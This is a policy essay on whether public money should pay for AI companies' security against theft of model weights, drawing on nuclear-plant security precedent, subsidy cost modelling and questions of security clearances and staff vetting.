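Nuclear plants are the closest precedent, because their private owners run them for profit and an attack could hurt many other people. The owners hire and pay their own guards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, the industry reported in the early 2010s that it had more than 5,000 guards at 65 sites. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests them with mock attacks. In 2012 it ran 23 of these inspections and found shortcomings in 11, and in one exercise the mock attackers destroyed or damaged a complete set of vital equipment.

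The owners' duty has a limit, set out in section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). An applicant for a license need not provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person." The rule dates from the 1960s, when a power company wanted to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, refused to consider the possibility and made its refusal a general rule, which is still in force.

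In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit upheld the commission. The court recounted the commission's three reasons: a civilian company couldn't predict an enemy's attack or design against it; the military traditionally dealt with such attacks, and all citizens shared the burden; and much of the relevant information was secret. The commission called the risk of enemy attack one "that is shared by the nation as a whole." But the court also wrote that Congress expected an owner to prove its plant secure against the owner's "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity."

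The later history of the enemy rule weakens the argument it seems to offer for public payment, that AI companies should defend against criminals and the state against foreign governments. In 1994, after a truck bomb at the World Trade Center, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to install vehicle barriers. The industry cited the enemy rule, but the NRC rejected the argument, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The NRC saw a large practical difference between stopping a missile and building a barrier.

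The industry tried again when the regulator rewrote its standard after the 2001 attacks, and failed again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires owners to prepare for attacks that a private security force can reasonably be expected to repel, whoever sends the attackers. It also added cyberattacks to the threats owners must prepare for. Owners' duties are limited partly because the law bars private guards from having the most powerful weapons. The regulator expected those duties to grow if owners gained access to better means of defense.

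Public Citizen, a consumer group, told the court that this standard unlawfully limited public protection on grounds of cost. The NRC denied this, and the court upheld the agency's decision to leave air attacks out of the standard, though one of the three judges dissented in part. Federal agencies are responsible for stopping a hijacked airliner, while plant owners must prepare to limit the damage if one hits. The NRC also rejected federal guards, because a plant would then have two groups of employees under different commands, both responsible for reactor safety during an attack.

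So the owner's duty depends on what a private company can do, and the attacker's nationality makes little difference. Under this test, an AI company would be responsible for most of the SL5 list, since no law reserves isolated networks, windowless rooms or encrypted chips for the armed forces. The government would have to break into foreign spy agencies' computers to find out what they are planning, which a company can't lawfully do, and share classified warnings, which a company can't otherwise see.

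The precedent is less favorable to AI companies when the threat is theft. The enemy rule covers attacks and sabotage and doesn't mention theft. Power plants only have to protect against sabotage because their used fuel is too big, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. Fuel facilities that hold material usable in weapons have to meet a separate standard against theft. Model weights are more like that material, and they are easier to steal because a thief only has to copy them. The D.C. Circuit also listed keeping nuclear material "in private hands secure against loss or diversion" among Congress's goals for licensing. The enemy rule therefore gives little support to a company that wants public money to protect its weights from spies, though it is more useful to a company worried about a military strike on its data center.

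The United States may be shifting some of the cost of guarding nuclear plants to the public. In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed to drop its minimum of ten armed responders per plant and let owners rely partly on police or other outside forces, or entirely with the agency's approval. The proposal would also loosen rules on drug testing and much else, and the agency estimates that all the changes together would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

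The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) attacked the plan as a way to save owners money, and warned that local police may arrive late and lack the necessary training. The group has long campaigned for stricter nuclear security, but its point about money is sound. If an owner dismisses guards and relies on the police, local taxpayers take on part of the cost, even though no budget lists a grant.

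Nuclear plant owners will run the mock attacks themselves by 2028, with the regulator observing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) stresses that plants must still meet its requirements. The change is a warning for AI policy, because a rule that makes companies pay for their own security depends on the government's willingness to keep checking compliance.

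Choosing to build a target doesn't by itself make a company responsible for every possible attack, though critics of a subsidy often stress that AI companies made that choice. Nuclear owners made it too, and the law didn't require them to shoot down missiles. But in Siegel's case the court accepted that such a burden would stifle an industry that Congress was trying to create, whereas frontier AI attracts investors without that kind of protection. The closest equivalent to a Cuban missile in AI security is probably a foreign agency that has spent decades placing people and equipment inside a company's suppliers. The company can screen its staff and inspect its hardware at its own expense, but finding the agency's other agents is work for counterintelligence services, which taxpayers already fund.

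## Is it corporate welfare?

Opponents of public money for AI companies often call it corporate welfare. The phrase is usually an insult, but the claim can be tested if it means public money that mainly enriches a company's owners, doesn't change what the company does, or protects it from competitors. A payment can meet one of these criteria but not the others. For instance, a grant might get a company to build defenses it otherwise wouldn't have, and still leave its owners richer.

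If a company could easily pay for its own security, more of a subsidy is likely to end up with its owners. But the company's wealth doesn't prove that the subsidy is corporate welfare.

### Can the companies pay?

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's proceeds at about $79.4 billion, with another $26 billion to come from partners such as Google and Nvidia.

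Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of the loss was an accounting adjustment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss.

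The operating loss, which leaves out such adjustments, is a better guide to whether the business covers its costs. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that this loss was $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic mainly blamed the price of computing power bought under short-term deals.

OpenAI is under more strain. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. By December the company was struggling to close the round, for which it had first sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and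 took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Google can draw on the profits of its parent, Alphabet.

There are few public estimates of what SL5 would cost. In an IFP essay, Nevo proposes full-scale SL5 data centers that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as it does with the national laboratories, and expects them to require "tens of billions in funding." Nevo gives no exact sum, so the table uses $20 billion and $50 billion.

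| Yardstick | Amount | $20 billion as a share | $50 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's valuation | $1.5 trillion | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895.4 billion | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit, end of September 2026 | $146.6 billion | 14% | 34% |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | 60% | 151% |
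| OpenAI's valuation | $1.25 trillion | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI's chip and data center commitments | $665 billion | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | $34 billion | 59% | 147% |

These shares probably overstate the burden. Nevo's estimate appears to be for complete data centers, which the companies are building in large numbers anyway and which several companies could share. But a company that applied SL5 rules to all its computing might pay more. If the rules added 5 percent to Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments, the extra cost would be about $45 billion.

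Supporters of a subsidy can reply that a valuation isn't cash. Anthropic has $70 billion in spending commitments due within twelve months. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, judged that the company has ample cash for now but will probably run through it quickly if it can't raise more soon. Anthropic also owes $6.2 billion, which it describes as substantial debt.

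The reply is correct but weak in Anthropic's case, because a high valuation lets a company raise cash by giving up very little ownership. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by selling new shares worth about 1.3 percent of the enlarged company. Investors bought about four times that much in November. About 600 current and former OpenAI employees have also turned paper wealth into cash, selling $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company, has promised an initial $25 billion to philanthropic causes, more than the lower of the two SL5 figures.

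The reply is stronger for OpenAI. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it won't run out of money soon, but investors have become harder to persuade. If they stopped funding it, OpenAI would have to cut spending, while its weights would remain just as attractive to foreign spy agencies. A government might then have reason to pay for guarding the weights, but it could limit the money to that purpose, for example by taking custody of them, without rescuing the shareholders.

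A company that can afford more security may still choose not to buy it. In the invented example, where others bear 90 percent of the harm from a theft, the company spends $266 million instead of the $950 million that would be best for society, because spending the full $950 million would leave it $468 million worse off. This is true whether the company has $1 billion or $146.6 billion available. The companies' wealth means they don't need public money, but it doesn't close the gap between what they spend and what the public would want. It does make a mandate more practical, since a rich company can comply without going bankrupt.

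### Would the money change what they do?

Suppose the government gives the company in the example a lump-sum grant of $500 million. Spending another dollar on security would still save the company less than a dollar, so it keeps spending $266 million on security, and its owners are $500 million richer. By the definition above, this is corporate welfare on at least two counts.

A lump sum could make a difference if the company wanted the security but couldn't afford even the $266 million. Anthropic's accounts show that it can afford that much for now, and OpenAI's probably show the same.

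Even if the company must spend the $500 million subsidy on security, it can stop spending its own $266 million, so taxpayers would pay $500 million for $234 million of new security.

The 90 percent matching grant does better because it raises the company's spending all the way to $950 million. Taxpayers pay $855 million of that, but only $684 million of the spending is new, so each new dollar costs them $1.25.

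A smaller match costs taxpayers less in total but more for each dollar of security spending it adds. With a 25 percent match, the company would spend $315 million, only $49 million more than it would have without the match. Taxpayers would pay $79 million, or about $1.61 for each added dollar, because most of their money would match the $266 million the company would have spent anyway.

The government could avoid that waste by matching only the spending above $266 million. The company would still spend $950 million, and taxpayers would pay 90 percent of the additional $684 million, or about $615 million. The table compares these designs in millions of dollars. The owners' gain is the fall in the company's security bill and expected losses, plus any cash it keeps. Everyone else's gain is the fall in their expected harm, minus the taxes they pay.

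| Policy | Security spending | Cost to taxpayers | Owners' gain | Everyone else's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum grant of $500 million | 266 | 500 | 500 | −500 |
| The same $500 million, for security only | 500 | 500 | 401 | 710 |
| 25 percent match | 315 | 79 | 72 | 302 |
| 90 percent match | 950 | 855 | 387 | 1,091 |
| 90 percent match above $266 million | 950 | 615 | 148 | 1,331 |
| Mandate to spend $950 million | 950 | 0 | −468 | 1,946 |

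Owners get about a quarter of the net benefit from the ordinary 90 percent match, and a tenth if the match starts at $266 million, so neither grant mainly enriches them. But both grants leave owners better off than no policy would, and a mandate would produce the same security at no cost to the treasury. A voter could reasonably object to that while agreeing that the grant does more good than harm.

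The fifth row assumes that the government knows the $266 million figure. If the company persuades officials that the figure is $100 million, the grant rises from $615 million to about $765 million. Officials could instead base the figure on past spending, as one version of the US tax credit for research does by rewarding only spending above half of a company's average over the previous three years. But security budgets at AI companies are growing quickly, so an average of past years would be well below what they already planned to spend next year. A company that expected the scheme could also hold back spending to lower its average.

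A generous match would also tempt a company to describe ordinary costs as security. If it relabeled $200 million of routine computer maintenance, a 90 percent match would pay it $180 million for no added security.

The windfall is much smaller for the hardest kinds of security. In the harder version of the example, the company would spend nothing extra on its own. A 90 percent match would lead to about $4.7 billion in new spending, of which taxpayers would pay $4.3 billion. The owners would still gain about $750 million because their model would be safer, but everyone else would gain about $6.8 billion after tax.

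The charge that a subsidy pays for what companies would do anyway applies mostly to the lower levels of RAND's scale. Companies already have their own reasons to reach SL3. Anthropic has also committed to finishing most of a long list of improvements by July 2027, so a grant toward that list would largely pay for work it has already promised. The charge is weak for SL5 measures that no company has shown any intention of buying, provided those measures work. If the experts who doubted that anything could hinder a top-priority state operation are right, a grant would change what the company does without protecting anyone.

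### Would aid shield the leaders from rivals?

A small company can own a dangerous model. Suppose a theft would cost the company only $1 billion, because it has fewer customers to lose, but would do the same $90 billion of harm to everyone else. On its own, the company would spend $50 million on security, although the best amount for society would be about $904 million. Its shortfall would be larger than the market leader's, and it would have less money to cover it.

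If the government paid 90 percent of both companies' security bills, the smaller company's spending would rise to $266 million, with taxpayers paying $240 million, and the leader's would rise to $950 million, with taxpayers paying $855 million. The leader, which has more to lose, would get more than three times as much public money, and the smaller company's model would still be much easier to steal. To bring the smaller company up to $904 million, the government would have to pay almost 99 percent of its bill.

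A mandate isn't neutral either. Forcing the smaller company to spend $904 million would leave it about $764 million worse off, compared with $468 million for the leader. That might be enough to push it out of the business or into a merger with a larger firm. Some critics of regulation worry about this, and it is the best argument about competition in favor of public help, because a strict security rule with no aid might protect the leaders from competition more than a grant would.

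Nevo's IFP essay also argues that the leading US companies compete so intensely that any one of them would put itself at a disadvantage by investing heavily in security while its rivals didn't. A grant would reduce that disadvantage, but so would a rule that bound all of them. The argument is a reason to act on every company at once, but not a reason to prefer grants to rules.

The effect on competition also depends on what the public pays for. If a grant funds security tools that anyone can use, smaller developers benefit along with the leaders. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies share their own security research in this way. Money for one company's buildings helps only that company and may help it again if an agency later decides to buy only from developers with such buildings.

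Zelikow and colleagues favor a large partnership between government and AI companies, but they acknowledge the danger. They think frontier work may be a natural oligopoly, meaning that its costs are so high that only a few firms can survive. They argue that companies with special government support should not be able to use it for unfair competitive advantage. They point out that the United States has dealt with this in the past by limiting how far favored companies could expand into neighboring businesses or combine with their rivals. For example, a company that took public money for its data centers might have to accept limits on buying its competitors.

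The leading companies also face foreign competition, chiefly from cheaper Chinese models. After executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had spent several weeks warning about those models, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) urged Republicans not to confuse a real challenge from China with pressure from companies that wanted protection from the market.

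Guarding a company's model weights protects it from competitors that would use a stolen copy. This protection is no more corporate welfare than arresting shoplifters is. How well Anthropic guards its weights doesn't affect a Chinese company that trains its own model. But if public money covered a large part of a company's ordinary security bill, it would free cash for other uses, including price cuts, and so could help the company compete with rivals that had stolen nothing.

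### The argument over a federal backstop

The fiercest argument yet over public money for these companies was about data centers. Tangermann's *No Bailouts* recounts that on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen." A backstop is a government promise to repay a loan if the borrower can't. It costs the government nothing at first and lets the company borrow more cheaply, but taxpayers bear the loss if the business fails.

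Friar withdrew the remark almost immediately, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. He added that governments should not pick winners or losers and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions (post reproduced in Tom's Hardware, 2025).

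David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, announced that there would be no federal bailout for AI and said that if one company failed, others would take its place. Officials told reporters that the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wasn't satisfied. In a letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she pointed out that Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, had written to the White House on October 27 asking for other kinds of help. According to Warren, OpenAI wanted the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and to provide loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest.

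In the letter, Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools but objected to using them in a way that puts taxpayers at risk while "billionaire executives and investors reap all the benefits." Warren also feared that OpenAI was entangling itself with the wider economy so that the government would have no choice but to rescue it. In a separate letter, Warren asked OpenAI when it would seek or accept government financial support.

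In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) argued that the fear of a rescue was overblown. He rejected the comparison with banks because technology companies fail all the time and none is too big to fail. That is harder to accept now that two frontier AI companies are valued above $1 trillion and have together promised to spend more than $1.5 trillion. A rescue also becomes more likely if the government depends on a company's models for defense, since it would then have its own reason to keep the company in business.

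Similar complaints came from the left and the right. The Nation (2026) criticized companies for using the race with China to win ambitious and unconditional public support, on top of the tax breaks that their data centers already get. It argued that this framing makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic. A writer in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, compared AI with green energy and argued that Americans should not have to subsidize a speculative industry. Bloomberg's opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* said recipients of any aid should have to disclose overlapping state and local tax deals, share revenue with local communities, and repay money if the promised benefits don't appear.

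Hardly anyone in these arguments mentioned security, so the critics' position on it is unclear. A loan guarantee for a data center mainly helps a company grow, and its benefits go first to the owners and customers, whereas a grant to keep spies out of the data center could protect people who never use the product. Still, The Nation's complaint about national-security arguments applies especially to security grants, because outsiders can't easily check whether the money made a secret system safer.

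*Closing the AI Security Gap* comes closest to objecting that AI companies can afford their own security. It argues that companies with such high valuations should put their own capital into research on stronger protection, and notes that many of their leaders warn of catastrophe themselves. Yet it also asks for federal money. These positions are compatible if public money goes only to things the companies couldn't or wouldn't buy, but the essay doesn't set that limit.

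### What supporters of public financing answer

Francis (2026), who runs a company that sells AI tools to police forces, wants the government to guarantee or directly finance the training of the most advanced models. A company has to pay for training out of what it earns from customers, but a rival who distills the model, or runs a free Chinese one, skips much of that cost and can charge less. If customers leave, Francis argues, the American companies lose their reason to develop better models, and the armed forces lose a supplier they have come to depend on.

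Francis also argues that if officials hold back a product for national security, the government should, in fairness, help pay to develop it. The government already limits who may use the strongest models. Anthropic sells the public Fable, a version of its Mythos model with reduced capabilities, and reserves Mythos itself for government and selected cybersecurity customers.

This answers the first two charges well when the state forbids a company to sell its best model and wants that model for itself. The payment is then compensation or a purchase, and it changes what the company does. The same reasoning would cover the cost of guarding a model that the government told a company to keep but not sell. It doesn't cover security for models that a company sells freely for its own profit.

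Francis openly says that the money would be meant to keep American companies ahead of subsidized foreign ones, and compares them with the steel mills and tire factories that the United States let go. The aid would therefore protect its recipients from competitors by design, so its defenders have to argue that losing this industry would be worse for the country than favoring a few firms. Francis also concedes that the plan may be unnecessary, because the companies are still "remarkably well-funded" and customers may go on preferring American models.

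Zelikow and colleagues are more doubtful that government money could replace private capital, because the sums are so large. They see public money mainly as payment for services, under long contracts that don't depend on each year's budget, so that companies can justify heavy investment. They argue that governments that do provide capital gain more say in how the companies handle the risks of their technology. This runs against the usual complaint about corporate welfare, because a subsidy would buy the public some control, as long as the government bargained for it before paying.

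### Taking shares in return

Another answer to the charge that subsidies enrich owners is for the government to take shares in the companies it subsidizes. The Trump administration did this with the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, converting $8.9 billion of unpaid grants into almost 10 percent of the company at $20.47 a share. Congress had set aside the grants for Intel to build factories and make secure chips for the military.

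The deal divided politicians in unusual ways. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, supported it because it would give taxpayers a share of any profit made with their money. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, called it a step toward socialism.

The Intel deal has a mixed record on the three charges. Taxpayers received something that could rise in value, which a plain grant would not have given them. But Intel was already due most of the money if it met agreed targets, and the new deal relaxed those conditions. It also canceled the government's right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it. These changes weakened the public's power to make sure that Intel did what the grants were for. The government also now profits when Intel does well, which gives it a reason to favor Intel over other American chipmakers.

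A newsletter essay, *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?*, extends the idea to AI security. It argues that owning shares would give the government a common interest with the companies in keeping weights out of hostile hands, and could bring quicker security clearances and better intelligence sharing. But the government could speed up clearances and share intelligence without owning shares, and its interest in preventing the theft of a dangerous model hardly depends on a share of the profits.

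At current valuations, the shares would also be tiny. The $855 million from the 90 percent match would buy about 0.06 percent of Anthropic at its November price, and $20 billion would buy a little over 1 percent. If the government paid that price, it would be making an investment rather than a gift to the owners. But the company could treat the cash like a lump-sum grant and keep spending $266 million on security. To get the other $684 million in security spending, the government would have to write the security requirements into the contract.

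## Are cleared people and state expertise the real shortage?

A contract can require a company to build stronger defenses, but somebody has to know how to build them. The specialists who doubt that money is the main shortage think the companies lack both people with government security clearances and the knowledge those people have.

An economist would call such a shortage a binding constraint, meaning the one thing that limits progress, so that adding more of anything else doesn't help. A bakery whose only oven is always full can't bake more bread by buying flour.

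If the supply of specialists is what limits security work, a subsidy mostly raises their pay. Suppose the specialists available to the company in the invented example can do only $400 million worth of useful work at current fees. Without a subsidy, the company wants $266 million worth, so the limit doesn't affect it. With a 90 percent matching grant, it would want $950 million worth. It would bid against its rivals for the same people until fees reached almost five times their original level, when it would no longer want more work than they could do. Taxpayers would pay about $1.8 billion of the nearly $2 billion bill, and the company would get only $134 million worth of extra work. Over time the high pay would draw more people into the field, so the waste would shrink.

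Written out as an argument, the claim about AI companies runs like this:

1. Stopping the most capable intelligence services takes knowledge that only states have.
2. Governments keep that knowledge classified.
3. A company can't buy the clearances that would let its staff see it.
4. So giving the company cash won't help it stop those services.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that companies have already done everything useful that money can buy.

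### Does it take a state to stop a state?

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of the claim in *AI Security Priorities*. They estimate that with private investment, companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active help from the national security agencies. They argue that only the government has the necessary powers, such as running secure sites with classified protections and using counterintelligence to catch foreign agents.

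Several of the paper's authors work for RAND or for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers. The authors disclose that Irregular could profit if governments took the paper's advice, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for signs of bias. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, is also an author, so the paper does not independently confirm RAND's earlier view that SL5 will probably need government help.

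The authors also want governments to fund security that companies can't justify commercially, which makes sense only if funding is short as well as cleared people and state expertise. The more than 20 experts they consulted from industry, government and civil society didn't treat a lack of vetted people as the main problem. The experts ranked stricter background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The top ten for importance includes measures only a state could supply, with a national strategy for deterring theft in first place. But it also includes encrypted computing, tamper-proof hardware for weights and mathematical proofs of security, which engineers can develop without a clearance. The rankings cover AI security in general, so they are only a rough guide to what would stop the theft of weights.

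The draft SL5 standard is more specific. Of its forty-odd controls, Thiergart and colleagues mention government help in three:

- **Personnel screening.** The help could come through classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws.
- **Genuine components.** A federal program called Trusted Foundry certifies chip suppliers. It could help with some parts, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.
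- **Encryption between sites.** Government agencies and their contractors can buy encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues say these may be preferable if the government cooperates.

For chips and encryption, the government offers something better than the commercial product, and the draft gives a commercial fallback. Vetting is the only area where the drafters doubt that private methods are enough. The draft lets a company's own security chief, instead of a government inspector, certify its secure rooms, but the drafters leave open whether that certification means much. Later versions may rely more on the state.

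Gekker and colleagues overstate the case when they list isolated facilities among the things companies can't build independently. The draft standard calls for companies to build them, and Anthropic already has prototypes of isolated networks.

Governments lack some of the missing knowledge too. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's recommended measures, from SL2 to SL4, with existing US and international standards. They found no detailed standard for several of them, including monitoring how software uses the weights and limiting how much data can leave a network. No agency has a classified manual on guarding a file of a trillion numbers that thousands of customers query at once. Someone will have to do that research, and money can pay for it.

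### What the RAND interviews can support

Much of the evidence that companies need government expertise comes from interviews that Mitch and colleagues held between January and March 2025 with 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the security profession. They asked which controls were hardest for AI companies and where the government could help most. Relatively few of the interviewees were current employees of AI companies, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was taking office. The study is therefore a good account of what the government could offer, but thin evidence of what the companies lack.

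Some of the interviews also count against the claim. If companies lacked classified knowledge, those that received government intelligence should have found it valuable. Interviewees said that the intelligence is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies have to deal with too many agencies. One person from industry complained that officials share too much technical detail, such as the internet addresses attackers use, which companies can often get themselves, when executives needed an assessment of which states were targeting them and how hard.

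Commercial firms sell much of the technical material. Google, for example, owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins by state hackers, and publishes its own research on them. But governments have an advantage because they spy on foreign intelligence services and learn about their priorities, their recruits, and the tools they haven't used yet.

Companies can get that knowledge without clearances. Agencies sometimes write a short unclassified version of a secret report, called a tearline, that leaves out how they learned the facts. Mitch and colleagues recommend writing more tearlines for AI companies. A tearline can go to everyone on a security team, whereas a cleared employee has to read the full report in a secure room and can't tell most colleagues what it says. Some intelligence is too sensitive to share in any version, and an agency may take weeks to approve a tearline's wording.

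### Who can get a clearance

A security clearance is the US government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information. People can't apply for one on their own. A company first needs its own clearance, which a federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor, normally because a contract requires access to classified information. The company can then put forward the employees who need that access.

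Each employee fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, homes, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and lying on it is a crime. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most federal vetting, checks records and interviews people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results and decides whether to grant clearance. Automated checks of criminal, financial and terrorism databases continue after that, and cleared staff may see only the secrets their work requires.

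The government pays for contractors' security clearance investigations, and a Top Secret investigation costs several thousand dollars. A company worth $1.5 trillion can't speed up the process by offering to pay more.

But a company can qualify for clearances by selling to the government, so the claim that they are out of reach is too strong. Google already handles classified data. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Classified work under such contracts can justify clearances for the staff who do it, but not for the much larger group that guards the company's commercial models. Mitch and colleagues suggest extending clearances to AI staff whose work matters to the country, even without a government contract.

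Anthropic has asked the White House for faster clearances for people in the industry. That is some evidence of a shortage money can't fix, but not strong evidence, because clearances also help a company win government business.

Citizenship is a harder limit because only US citizens can hold a clearance. In rare cases, a noncitizen with special expertise can get a limited authorization, no higher than the Secret level. Naturalized researchers are eligible for clearances, though officials look closely at their foreign ties. AI companies employ many noncitizen researchers, and Mitch and colleagues warn that requiring clearances for sensitive jobs could shut out talented people and slow the work.

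The SL5 draft requires everyone who uses the sealed network to work inside a protected area, and anyone without the company's highest internal clearance needs an escort to enter one. If companies replaced that internal clearance with a government one, a Canadian or Indian researcher using the network would need an escort all day. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

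Clearances also fail to stop some insiders. Edward Snowden held one when he copied NSA files in 2013, and so did Jack Teixeira, the air guardsman who posted Pentagon documents online a decade later. A clearance lowers the risk from insiders, and the rule that two people must be present reduces some of the remaining risk.

### How long is the queue?

Mitch and colleagues feared that adding AI staff would lengthen DCSA's already large backlog, which has since shrunk by more than half. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, puts the agency's inventory at roughly 259,000 cases in late 2024 and 100,696 at the end of March 2026. The *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the federal government, gives an official count of about 117,000 at the end of 2025, down 56 percent since that January.

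Waiting times have improved less clearly. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* reports figures for all applicants, and ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports them for contractors, the group that would include AI companies. A newer contractor figure from ClearanceJobs averages all cases instead of the fastest 90 percent, so it isn't comparable with the older ones.

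| Measure | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, all applicants, fastest 90%, October to December 2025 | 92 | 205 |
| Whole process, contractors, fastest 90%, same quarter | 156 | 227 |
| Whole process, contractors, average of all cases, newer measure | not given | 243 |
| Investigation only, January to March 2026 | 44 | 57 |

Most of a contractor's wait for a clearance now seems to come before and after the investigation, while people prepare the file or an official decides the case. ClearanceJobs reported that decisions were taking longer even as the total time for Top Secret clearances fell.

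None of these numbers is very reliable. According to *What DCSA Actually Does*, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of the official data on timing was inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 percent. In another report, GAO found that agencies had missed their targets for nearly every phase of the process and that Top Secret cases had taken longer and longer from 2022 to 2025.

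The agency hopes AI will help. An official said in June 2026 that the software makes "little tiny decisions" and passes the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). AI may have cut individual tasks from months to hours, but the total wait for contractors was still around eight months in the newest figures.

Even so, the queue is weak evidence that clearances are the binding constraint. If five AI companies each put forward 1,000 people, the 5,000 new cases would add about 5 percent to the March 2026 inventory. An eight-month wait is also short compared with the years that new chips and buildings would take, so a company that started vetting its staff when it ordered the chips would have cleared people long before the buildings were ready.

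The wait for clearances matters if a company leaves vetting until last. An average Top Secret case takes eight months, longer than the six months the SL5 Task Force allows for a switch to SL5. Companies would have to get their people cleared in advance, which current rules don't allow without a contract that requires cleared staff.

### Vetting without a clearance

The government could also vet AI staff without giving them access to secrets. A clearance serves two separate purposes. It lets a person read classified intelligence, which only a small security team needs to do. It also shows an employer that the government has found no sign that the person works for a foreign power, which is useful to know about anyone with access to the weights.

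Companies can do part of the second job themselves. The SL5 Task Force has designed five internal levels of sensitivity. Staff fill in a private version of the government questionnaire, and at the top two levels the company also interviews them and their references. It rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But it can use only records that a private employer may lawfully see, which exclude intelligence files. State laws limit company screening further. California bars employers from asking about criminal records on an initial job application, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how closely companies may monitor staff in California and Illinois.

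The threat justifies more than ordinary background checks. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean agents who got American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Those checks look mostly at criminal records and past jobs, so they would miss a foreign intelligence contact or a debt that left someone open to blackmail.

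Mitch and colleagues describe two versions of government help. In the fuller one, DCSA would carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as the search for links to foreign intelligence, and give its findings to the company, which would then decide whether to hire the person. This could cover foreign nationals but would need new legal powers. In the lighter version, the company would send names to an agency, which would check them against its databases and answer pass or fail.

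The lighter version has precedents. Port workers need a federal credential that requires identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants submitted names for comparison with the terrorism watchlist until the program's legal authority expired in 2023, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

A name check finds only people the government already suspects, and a competent foreign service would choose a recruit with a clean record. It also flags innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and the check catches three of the spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 53 people, 50 of them innocent. If the company dismissed them all, it would lose many good researchers and risk lawsuits, so it would need a way to investigate each case and hear appeals.

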